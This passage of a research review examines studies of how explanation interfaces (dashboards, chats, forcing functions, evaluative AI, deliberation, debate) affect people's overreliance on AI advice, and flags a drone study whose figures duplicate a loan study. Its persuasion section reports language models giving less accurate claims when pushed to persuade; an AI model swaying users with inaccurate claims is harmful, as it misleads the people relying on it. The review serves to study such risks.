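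The counts of right answers avoid this problem because they include all three of the AI's mistakes for every participant. The GPT-4 chat still comes last, with 0.20 right answers out of three compared with 0.45 for the dashboard. So the direction of the result does not depend on how the researchers handled the empty cases, although the size of the gap in RSR might. Other researchers can recalculate that gap from the code and data in *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025).

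### What happened to understanding and trust

The paper's tests do not support the abstract's further claim that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The thesis gives the averages for the four original groups.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Steering chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations helped me understand the influential features (1–5) | – | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
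| I understand why the system gave specific explanations (1–5) | – | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| My understanding improved over the tasks (1–5) | – | 3.93 | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| Match between own reasons and the model's (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| System seems understandable and predictable (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| System seems reliable and competent (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.30 | 3.28 | 3.41 |
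| Trust in the system (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

None of the differences between the dashboard and the two chats was significant. People with the dashboard even rated themselves slightly higher on the item most directly about understanding the system. He and colleagues therefore found no support for their hypothesis that chat improves understanding.

The paper claims "partial support" for its hypothesis about trust because chat users rated the system marginally more understandable and predictable, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The thesis describes the same hypothesis as not supported, which is the better reading. However, people who had any of these three interfaces found the system more understandable than people who saw only the recommendation.

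The study's objective measure of understanding is how closely a person's reasons match the model's. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower on it than the other interface groups. This doesn't necessarily mean they understood the model less, because the measure uses people's own reasons, so someone who understands the model but disagrees with it also scores lower. Across participants, the score correlated with how often they agreed with the AI (r = 0.469). Even people who saw no explanation scored 0.79, presumably because anyone would expect credit history to matter.

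The interfaces did influence the reasons people gave. After seeing the recommendation, people without explanations replaced an average of 0.5 of the three features they gave as reasons, while people with the dashboard or a button-driven chat replaced nearly one. They could have been learning what the model used or adopting its reasons as their own, and we can't tell which from the question they were asked.

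Aishwarya suggests that chats produce a kind of passive learning that dashboards do not. In first decisions, made before the recommendation appeared, chat users' reasons matched the model's significantly better than those of people without explanations, while dashboard users' reasons did not match significantly better than that group's. But the claim depends on the direct comparison between the chats and the dashboard, which showed no significant difference.

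### An illusion that nobody measured

He and colleagues attribute the extra overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggest that a more polished conversation strengthens this illusion, which makes people accept the AI's advice too easily. The hypothesis is sensible, but the experiment did not measure the illusion. Participants rated their understanding only at the end, so the study has no before-and-after comparison like Rozenblit and Keil's.

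He and colleagues' evidence is correlational. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the features had a lower RSR (r = −0.293), as we would expect if that feeling were an illusion. But people whose reasons matched the model's more closely also had a lower RSR, with practically the same correlation (r = −0.297). If the problem were a gap between felt and actual understanding, the objective measure should have correlated with RSR differently than the self-rating did, unless it is too poor a measure of actual understanding.

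A general tendency to trust automation may explain part of the pattern. People with more of this tendency rated their understanding higher and had a lower RSR. The tendency could have led them both to feel well informed and to follow the AI too often, without one causing the other.

The explanation fits the GPT-4 group least well. This group accepted the most wrong advice, yet it reported less trust in the system than the other interface groups, though the difference was not significant. Its members were not significantly more confident in their decisions either, and their confidence rose over the first cases and then fell. A growing illusion of understanding should have made them more confident. Tiredness, or hearing GPT-4 repeat the recommendation, would explain high agreement without high trust, but these explanations are also guesses because neither has been tested.

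A smaller concern is that exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for the first four groups for failing an attention check or having missing data, but they do not report how many were excluded from each group. If the longer chats led more of the impatient participants to quit or fail the check, those remaining in the chat groups would have been more patient than those in the other groups.

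### A drone study with the same figures

A more recent paper, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), appears at first to confirm the result for the GPT-4 chat in a different field. It comes from a different team than the bird experiment. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI checked alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Each participant judged 20 alerts, 14 right and six wrong, and had either no explanation, a dashboard or a chat that ran on the language model Llama 3.1. The paper reports that the chat produced the most agreement with the AI and the lowest RSR.

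However, nearly all the figures for people's decisions are identical to those in the loan study. The table shows means with standard deviations, and H is again the Kruskal-Wallis statistic.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chat | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both papers | 0.74 ± 0.17 | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 33.66 |
| Switch fraction, both papers | 0.31 ± 0.34 | 0.57 ± 0.41 | 0.57 ± 0.41 | 19.14 |
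| RAIR, both papers | 0.35 ± 0.39 | 0.50 ± 0.44 | 0.48 ± 0.45 | 11.01 |
| RSR, both papers | 0.57 ± 0.46 | 0.29 ± 0.44 | 0.11 ± 0.29 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy, loan study | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 9.09 |
| Accuracy, drone study | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.10 | 9.09 |

Thirty-three of the 35 means, deviations and H values in the drone paper's table equal those in the loan study. The exceptions are the accuracy averages for the dashboard and the chat. The H values match even though He and colleagues calculated theirs from 306 people in five groups and the drone study had 57 people in three. The p-values differ because the same H gives a smaller p-value with three groups than with five.

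The drone paper reports an H of 38.26 for RSR, which also does not fit the study's sample. The rough calculation that reproduced the loan study's figure would give an H of about 10 for 57 people with the drone paper's means and standard deviations.

Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study, and no correction or public explanation of the match seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to produce results that match this closely. Until someone explains the match, the drone paper's reliance figures should not count as a replication of the loan study or as independent evidence about chat.

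## Experiments with dialogues that make the user reason first

The chats in the loan experiment let users decide how hard to think. Someone could open two explanations and accept the recommendation, and even steering people towards their own reasons made no significant difference to reliance. Other researchers have built interfaces that require some reasoning before or alongside the advice. Several of these involve no conversation, but they test the effect of required reasoning, which the loan chats lacked.

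The designs use three techniques: commitment, where the user settles on an answer before seeing the AI's; delay, where the interface slows the user down; and opposing evidence, where the user sees reasons against the answer that they or the AI favour. Commitment alone is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance, because everyone in the loan experiment answered first and many still followed wrong advice.

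### Holding back the advice

A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a "time-out" before a diagnosis, interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine and tested it on 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a similar-tasting replacement from another list. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

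Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation only after users clicked a button, made their own choice, or waited 30 seconds, depending on the design. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
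| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with these designs still did far worse than people who had no AI, and their accuracy across all questions was no higher than with an immediate explanation. The benefit was smaller when scoring also counted the replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of completely correct answers, from 3% to 9%, but the drop in how often people copied the AI's whole suggestion, from 30% to 26%, was not significant.

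A rough check using the averages suggests that forcing made people somewhat better at choosing which advice to reject, rather than just making them ignore the AI more. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation, 67% with forcing and 40% with no AI. To raise their score on the wrong advice from 8% to 27% by ignoring the AI at random, people would have had to ignore it in about 46% of cases. Their score on the right advice would then have dropped to about 57%, not 67%.

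The AI's mistakes were unusually easy to catch, though. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that, say, the rice was missing, whereas the loan applications contained no similar clue.

The experiment does not show which feature of the forcing designs helped. Deciding first adds commitment, the 30-second wait adds delay, and the button adds a small effort, but results did not differ significantly among the three. The wait also does not test delay alone, because Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use it to form their own answer. None of the designs added opposing evidence.

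Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. This holds for the complete decision, where forcing raised that group's success on wrong-advice questions from 2% to 11%, while everyone else had a non-significant rise from 3% to 6%. But on the choice of what to remove, the two groups gained about equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

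It is also unclear how far the result extends to conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes forcing functions as reducing automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do, but only in tasks where people get one piece of advice per decision. It says there was no known test of forcing functions as a defence against manipulative design in longer conversations with an AI.

### Explanations phrased as questions

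An explanation can also leave the last step of the reasoning to the reader. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. For an invented statement such as "Crime rose after the new arrivals came, so they caused it," a direct explanation would be that the argument is flawed because one event can follow another without being caused by it. Their method, AI-framed questioning, turns the same information into a question, such as "If one thing happens after another, does the first have to be the cause?"

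People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got direct explanations or no feedback. This was true even though the AI was always correct, so anyone who believed its explanations would have got every answer right. People apparently made better use of a hint they had to complete than of a conclusion they could accept or dismiss.

An experiment in which the AI is always right can't test whether questioning reduces overreliance, because there is no wrong advice to reject. A badly chosen question could also mislead readers, perhaps more effectively than a plain statement, because they would feel that they had reached the conclusion themselves. Comparing questions with direct explanations tests the effect of having readers draw the conclusion, which is different from the effects of committing to an answer, waiting or seeing opposing evidence.

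Another doubt is that the reported gain concerns flawed statements. People might have become better judges, or they might have become more suspicious of every argument. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of flawed arguments a person rejects, F the share of sound arguments they reject, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

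sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells flawed arguments from sound ones, and the criterion measures how readily they reject arguments of either kind. If questions raised the rejection of flawed arguments from 60% to 75%, and of sound ones from 20% to 34%, sensitivity would stay at about 1.1. The apparent improvement would come entirely from greater suspicion of both kinds of argument.

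Some extra suspicion may be welcome. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a page about the same project, reports that questioning also increased people's desire to check other sources. Checking would take time, but it is a sensible response to divisive claims.

*Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared interfaces for high-stakes decisions, found that reflective questions written by an AI did not make everyone more satisfied and did not significantly change how reliable users thought the system was. However, the paper suggests that the questions made the task seem simpler by pointing users to the main considerations.

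*Is That Clear?* (2026) studies clarifying questions, which a language model asks to learn what the user wants before it answers. These questions may improve the answer, but they don't prompt the user to examine it.

### Evidence for and against each option

Evaluative AI goes further and gives no recommendation. Tim Miller, whose work on explanation as a social act underlies much of the case for dialogue, proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user picks an option to consider, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. A loan officer inclined to approve an application would see the evidence for and against approval, and could then look at refusal in the same way. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

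Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their software measured each feature's "weight of evidence" for a price range:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this range) ÷ P(feature | any other range)].

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of the rest. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the weight. A positive weight is evidence for a high price, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which is evidence against. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds of a high price are 1 to 2, and learning that a house is well built raises them to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. The weights of different features add up if the features are independent within each price range.

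One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and was not told which price the evidence was about. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. Each participant judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong on six of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
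|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.19% | 58.75% | 75.58% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.86% | 54.21% | 53.30% |
| Difference, in points | 8.33 | 4.54 | 22.28 |
| Minutes spent | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, whether or not people saw evidence for the alternatives. People who saw this extra evidence agreed with right predictions far more often than those who saw only the unlabelled evidence, so they were much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They also took no longer.

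This is some of the best evidence that a design that makes people think can help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, and ignoring the AI would not easily explain it. When Le and colleagues asked a further 95 people to explain their choices, those who saw unlabelled evidence often disregarded it and judged from the features of the house. If ignoring the AI were enough to improve people's judgement, that condition should have produced a wide gap between agreement with right and wrong predictions, but it produced the narrowest.

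Still, unlabelled evidence is a weak comparison, because few real systems would show reasons without saying what they support. A fairer test of opposing evidence would keep the recommendation and add evidence for the alternatives. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) includes such a condition. It randomly assigned 290 people to work alone, with a recommendation, with an explained recommendation, with a recommendation and the chance to explore alternatives, or with evidence only, and measured both sensitivity and criterion.

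The calibration of people's confidence improved less than their choices did. Le and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how likely people thought their answer was to be right and whether it was, so lower is better. The evaluative group scored 0.267, significantly better than the 0.290 with recommendations and the 0.295 with unlabelled evidence. But by the paper's formula, someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25, better than all three groups.

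Seeing evidence for and against an answer does not protect users from mistakes when the evidence is misleading. For one house in the follow-up study, every feature pointed to a medium price and several pointed strongly against a high one. All participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

The participants also didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the evidence, and the software laid out all three options for them. The study therefore tests opposing evidence together with a hidden recommendation, and a fixed page with three columns might have worked just as well. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) comes closer to Miller's proposal, because its software shows no evidence until users ask for it. That gives users more control, but many may never ask for it.

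Software can also address a user's likely mistake without a dialogue. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without help more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without reducing accuracy. Some of the benefit people expect from a dialogue may therefore come from addressing the reader's own reasoning, which a well-informed author can also do in a fixed text.

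### Arguing with a language model

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, combined most of these ideas in a real conversation. Their participants, who had all been admitted to an American graduate programme, predicted whether applicants would be admitted to one. In the deliberation group, people first stated how much each attribute, such as grades, raised or lowered an applicant's chance of admission. The software then showed the admissions model's weights and highlighted the large disagreements, which people could discuss with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. The chatbot took its facts from the admissions model and its training data, and it both asked and answered questions.

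The model's weights could also move. If U is the model's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the user's argument as scored by the software, then

new weight = [(1 − U) × model's weight + S × user's weight] ÷ (1 − U + S).

Suppose the model gives an applicant's grades a weight of +13 points and the user gives them −5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the new weight is +4, halfway between the two. A stronger argument would move the weight closer to the user's figure, whether or not the user was right.

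The comparison group also predicted first, then saw the model's recommendation with a chart of its weights, and decided again. The deliberation group had 48 people, the comparison group had 51, and 54 people worked alone.

| | Recommendation and chart | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Rejected right advice | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 0.51 | 0.23 |
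| Trust (1–7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median seconds per decision | 33 | 236 |

Deliberation significantly improved accuracy and significantly reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice. It also slightly increased rejection of right advice, but not significantly. The drop in overreliance is significant under both the paper's reported p-value (p < 0.001) and the value of about 0.006 implied by its published means and standard deviations.

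The main worry is that each person judged only four applicants, and the model was right about two of them. When an AI is right half the time, people lose nothing by ignoring it. The deliberation group was not significantly more accurate than people working alone, so the discussion may only have kept people from abandoning their own answers. If so, they should also have rejected correct advice more often, and the near-equal rates of doing so (0.32 and 0.29) are evidence against this explanation. But with so few cases, the data are compatible with a rise in that rate of up to about 14 points. Ma and colleagues rightly warn that the result may not hold when the AI is more accurate.

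The conversations give some reason to think people found real faults in the model. It had a bias from its training data, adding 11 points for American applicants and subtracting 4 for Asian ones. Fifteen of the 48 people challenged this, and one asked, "Why does their country matter?" The chart also showed the weight for country, so people in the comparison group may have noticed the bias too but had no one to tell.

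Both groups made a first prediction, so that alone can't explain the difference. But the deliberation group committed in more detail, weighing each attribute separately. They also spent about seven times as long on each decision, faced arguments against their views, and saw the model revise its output toward their views. Any of these could have helped. Seeing the output change might have lowered people's trust in the model regardless of what the argument was about, and 13 people said they didn't know why or how it had changed.

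The study also doesn't show that arguing works better than ordinary chat, because it had no group that could only put questions to the same chatbot. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares an assistant that gives recommendations with a language model that builds on reasoning the user has already written instead of presenting a rival view. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests different forcing functions when people use AI to help them write. To isolate the value of being challenged, researchers would need to give two groups the same language model, facts and time, and have the model question only one group's reasoning.

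### What users paid in time and goodwill

The group averages in Buçinca and colleagues' study show a milder pattern than the one they describe in their abstract. They write there that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which is often claimed of designs that make people think. On five-point scales, however, people rated their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more mentally demanding.

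The stronger claim rests on correlations between individuals' ratings and their performance. People who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But a trusting person will follow more wrong advice with any design, so this doesn't show that designers must choose between an effective interface and a popular one. The 2026 paper on writing plans nevertheless repeats the finding in a stronger form, describing the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome.

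Ma and colleagues found a clearer drawback. Trust fell by about a point on a seven-point scale, which was arguably the right response to a model that was wrong half the time. People were also less satisfied with deliberation than with working alone, although 43 of the 48 who deliberated thought the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions. People who saw the chart were significantly more confident in their decisions than people working alone, but no more accurate. A satisfaction survey would have favoured the chart, even though it misled people more.

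Time is the more serious drawback. Deliberation took about 200 seconds longer per decision than reading the chart and raised accuracy by 7.4 points, or roughly 45 minutes of extra time for each additional right decision. Ma and colleagues also paid this group extra for the length of the session, so its members had less reason to hurry than a busy loan officer would. Le and colleagues' display, by contrast, added no measurable time, perhaps because people could compare the options at a glance.

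Ma and colleagues suggest saving deliberation for cases that are hard for both the person and the AI. That would make the added burden easier to justify, but someone has to identify those cases first. Relying on the AI's own uncertainty to find them would have missed two of the three mistakes in the loan experiment, because the model was highly confident in both.

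## Whether the exchange or the fluent wording changes decisions

Unlike a chart, a chat that runs on a language model responds to what the user asks and writes fluent prose. The GPT-4 chat in the loan experiment did both, so either could have caused its very low RSR. If the prose makes people accept wrong advice, a bank could keep the chat and have it reply with charts. If the exchange is the cause, a written report would be safer than any chat.

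### Four groups instead of two

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of fluent wording. One group sees a fixed chart, one reads fixed prose, one asks questions and gets charts, and one asks questions and gets prose. The figures below are invented and give the share of wrong advice each group accepts.

| | Fixed | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | 40% | 44% |
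| Prose | 50% | 60% |

A study that compared only the fixed chart with the prose chat would find a gap of 20 points and have no way to divide it. With all four groups, we can see that prose adds 10 points when the explanation is fixed, and that responding adds 4 when the explanation is a chart. The remaining 6 points appear only when prose and responses come together:

interaction = (60 − 50) − (44 − 40) = 6.

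The researchers would need the same table for right advice, because prose that raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally would not change how well people tell the two apart. All four groups would also need the same facts, which is hard to arrange because a language model that puts a chart into words can easily add reasons that aren't in the chart.

Detecting an interaction also takes many people. With 60 people per group and RSR scores that vary about as much as in the loan experiment (a standard deviation of roughly 0.45), the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of prose of about 0.16, but the interaction would have to be about 0.33 for the same chance of detection.

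The loan experiment tested two of the four combinations of exchange and wording. Its menu chat replied with ready-made charts and sentences, and its GPT-4 chat replied with new prose. RSR did not differ significantly between the two chats, and no group read a static prose explanation.

### Prose added to a prediction

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested fixed prose explanations on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases using a table of facts and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and learned the right answer after each case.

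A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a short explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations in all three styles were similar in length and difficulty. They appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once they were complete.

People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The increase was marginally significant with the persuasive style (p < 0.09), and reliance declined with the extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), and the explanations did not noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

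Before collecting any data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but it did neither. The neutral explanations raised reliance at least as much as the persuasive ones, so the increase probably didn't come from persuasive wording. The exaggerated language of the extreme style may even have put people off, and it made them much slower to answer once they had read the text.

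An exploratory analysis may explain why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the explanations seem to have weakened people's ability to tell the two apart.

The flat accuracy adds little support to that reading, because accuracy could have looked flat even if the extra reliance had been spread evenly over right and wrong predictions. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of cases, close to the average for these two tasks, and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net rise of 2 points. With 80 people per condition, the study would probably have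 missed any difference smaller than 4 or 5 points. The only evidence that much of the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions is the exploratory comparison, which the researchers describe cautiously.

Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 outperformed the AI when shown only its prediction, 25 with neutral explanations, and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles. The difference was not significant, but it gives no reason to think that persuasive explanations help.

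This experiment compared giving readers a prose explanation with giving them none, so it cannot show whether prose is worse than a chart. Its explanations also differed from those in the loan experiment, because GPT-4o made a prediction and then wrote reasons to support it, whereas the loan chat described a separate model.

### The same advice as a picture and as text

A 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues compared raw SHAP output, the usual kind of explanation, with stories that a language model had written from the same output. According to the summary by Marusich and colleagues, people found the stories more convincing than the raw output in 93% of cases, and they tended to understand the model much better when tested. But the stories did not affect how often people agreed with the AI.

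Written explanations did affect clinicians' decisions about chest X-rays. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge whether an AI had correctly identified a finding such as pneumonia. All had training in reading X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition.

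People agreed with the AI more often when they saw only a written explanation (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with heatmaps. When the AI was right but the explanation contained a lot of incorrect information, their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text. These differences cancelled out over all the cases, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

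The explanations that misled people most were the more accurate ones. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the AI was wrong but its explanation scored well, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation. For example, an explanation might describe a real shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A reader who checked the description against the image would find that it matched.

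When the AI was wrong, people who saw a heatmap with the text were 7.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the text. Both groups read the same kind of prose, so fluent wording does not by itself make people accept wrong advice. The heatmap may have let people check whether the AI had relied on the part of the image that the text described.

Participants nevertheless preferred the text, ranking it first on average. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although Kayser and colleagues used the same classifier for both.

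This is the most direct evidence here that wording matters, but the explanations given to the groups differed in information as well as form. The text was modelled on radiology reports and could describe how large, severe or certain a finding was, whereas a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the classifier. The differences in results were significant at the 0.05 level, but the researchers made many comparisons, so some could be due to chance.

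In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), judges guessed how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use would be, choosing from four ranges of error. They were right 41.7% of the time when given SHAP scores and figures on the model's past performance, and 39.2% of the time when also given a written explanation of the same information. The difference was not significant (p = 0.53).

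These judges were language models, however, which can read a table of SHAP scores without getting bored or confused, so prose has less to offer them than it would a person. This first experiment also doesn't support the paper's claim that prose inflates confidence, since average confidence rose only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5 when the prose was added (p = 0.62). In another experiment in the paper, prose made the judges less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data, and it would be worth testing whether people react the same way.

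The paper's placebo condition would also be useful in studies with people. It separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any text at all. If loan officers accepted more wrong advice after reading an uninformative paragraph, better explanations would not solve the problem.

### When an explainer seems human

Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, propose that interactive explanations in natural language might also influence decisions by making an AI seem more human. They suggest that this affects whether users believe the AI is trying to assist or persuade them, which in turn affects how much they rely on it. The proposal draws on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a consumer research theory of how people respond when they recognise an attempt to influence them.

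In principle, a chat could make users either more or less likely to follow advice. Users who see it as a helpful colleague may follow it too readily, while those who see it as a sales pitch may resist its good advice as well as its bad.

In the study, from the AMCIS 2026 information systems conference, 100 participants look for fake hotel reviews with either a static or an interactive explanation. The abstract gives the hypotheses but no results, so it suggests a possible mechanism without showing whether that mechanism operates.

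A sample of 100 would allow only a rough test. If the participants were split evenly and their scores varied as much as in the loan experiment, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in RSR of about 0.25. The link between humanness and reliance would also be hard to interpret, because people who find a chat humanlike may already be more trusting. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving two groups the same answers from the same chat, with one version written in the first person and the other in impersonal wording, like a form.

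A year earlier, two of the same researchers were more hopeful about dialogue. In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, a short ICIS conference paper, Lomo and Singh (2025) describe a comparison of static visualisations with natural-language dialogue, again using a deception-detection task. They expect, but do not show, that dialogue will help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The design changes both the wording and the responsiveness, so even a clear result would not show which was responsible.

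### Persuasion by message and by conversation

Research on political persuasion has compared static messages with conversations on a far larger scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political position, talked to a language model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word message that a language model had written for the same purpose.

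The table shows how many points each format moved people's opinions, compared with people no one had tried to persuade. The figures for the separate formats were calculated from the published differences and percentages.

| | Fixed message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.2 | about 10.1 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 | about 10.5 | 3.60 |

Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (both p < 0.001). The same model wrote the prose for both formats, so fluent wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

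The conversations were much longer, though, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The gap could come from the model's replies to people's objections, from the extra time, or from the extra arguments that fit into a longer text.

The number of checkable claims probably explains part of the gap between the conversations and the messages. Across persuasion styles, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. At that rate, the conversations would have needed 10 to 12 more claims than the messages to account for the whole gap. The average conversation in the three experiments contained only 5.6 claims, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more.

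Giving the models information about a participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, contributed less, adding 0.43 points on average. The models had this information in advance, so the result does not rule out a larger benefit from answering objections as they arise.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies. A survey of the wider literature, cited by Marusich and colleagues, also found more mixed results. Several exchanges usually persuade people more than a single message, but getting people to engage more with a fixed text can work about as well.

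Opinion change measures influence, not decision quality. The researchers assigned the positions and did not score any of them as correct, so a 10-point shift counted the same whether it moved someone towards a sensible view or away from one. A chat that swayed loan officers in either direction like this would influence them without making them better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

The experiments also show that models can become more persuasive while giving less accurate information. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. People were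 persuaded by the larger amount of information and did not adjust for its lower accuracy.

Most explainers are not instructed to persuade, so these figures cannot be applied directly to loan decisions, but the figures do suggest a risk with any chat that keeps giving reasons to accept a recommendation.

### Questioning an adviser that must defend its answer

An experiment could separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra text by having some people read a conversation in which somebody else had asked the questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions with known answers, so their experiment measures the quality of decisions as well as influence.

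Researchers asked 21 human judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judges could not read. In consultancy, a single language model that had read the story argued for one of the answers. The researchers assigned that answer, and it was wrong about half the time. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. The models could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared in it.

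For each format, the judges sometimes read a fixed transcript and sometimes took part themselves.

| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions | Nobody had asked questions |
| Live exchange | The judge asked questions | The judge could comment or ask questions after each round |

Judges were right about 78% of the time with one adviser and 88% with two debating. In a separate test without any transcript, people were right 60% of the time. Every format was limited to 900 words in total, so debate's higher accuracy did not come from giving judges more to read.

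Letting judges ask questions made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Accuracy was identical in fixed and live debates, and Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed and live consultancies. Because the single adviser in a consultancy was equally likely to be given the right or wrong answer, accuracy also measures how well judges told right answers from wrong ones. An accuracy of 78% means that judges accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and questioning the adviser did not reliably widen that gap.

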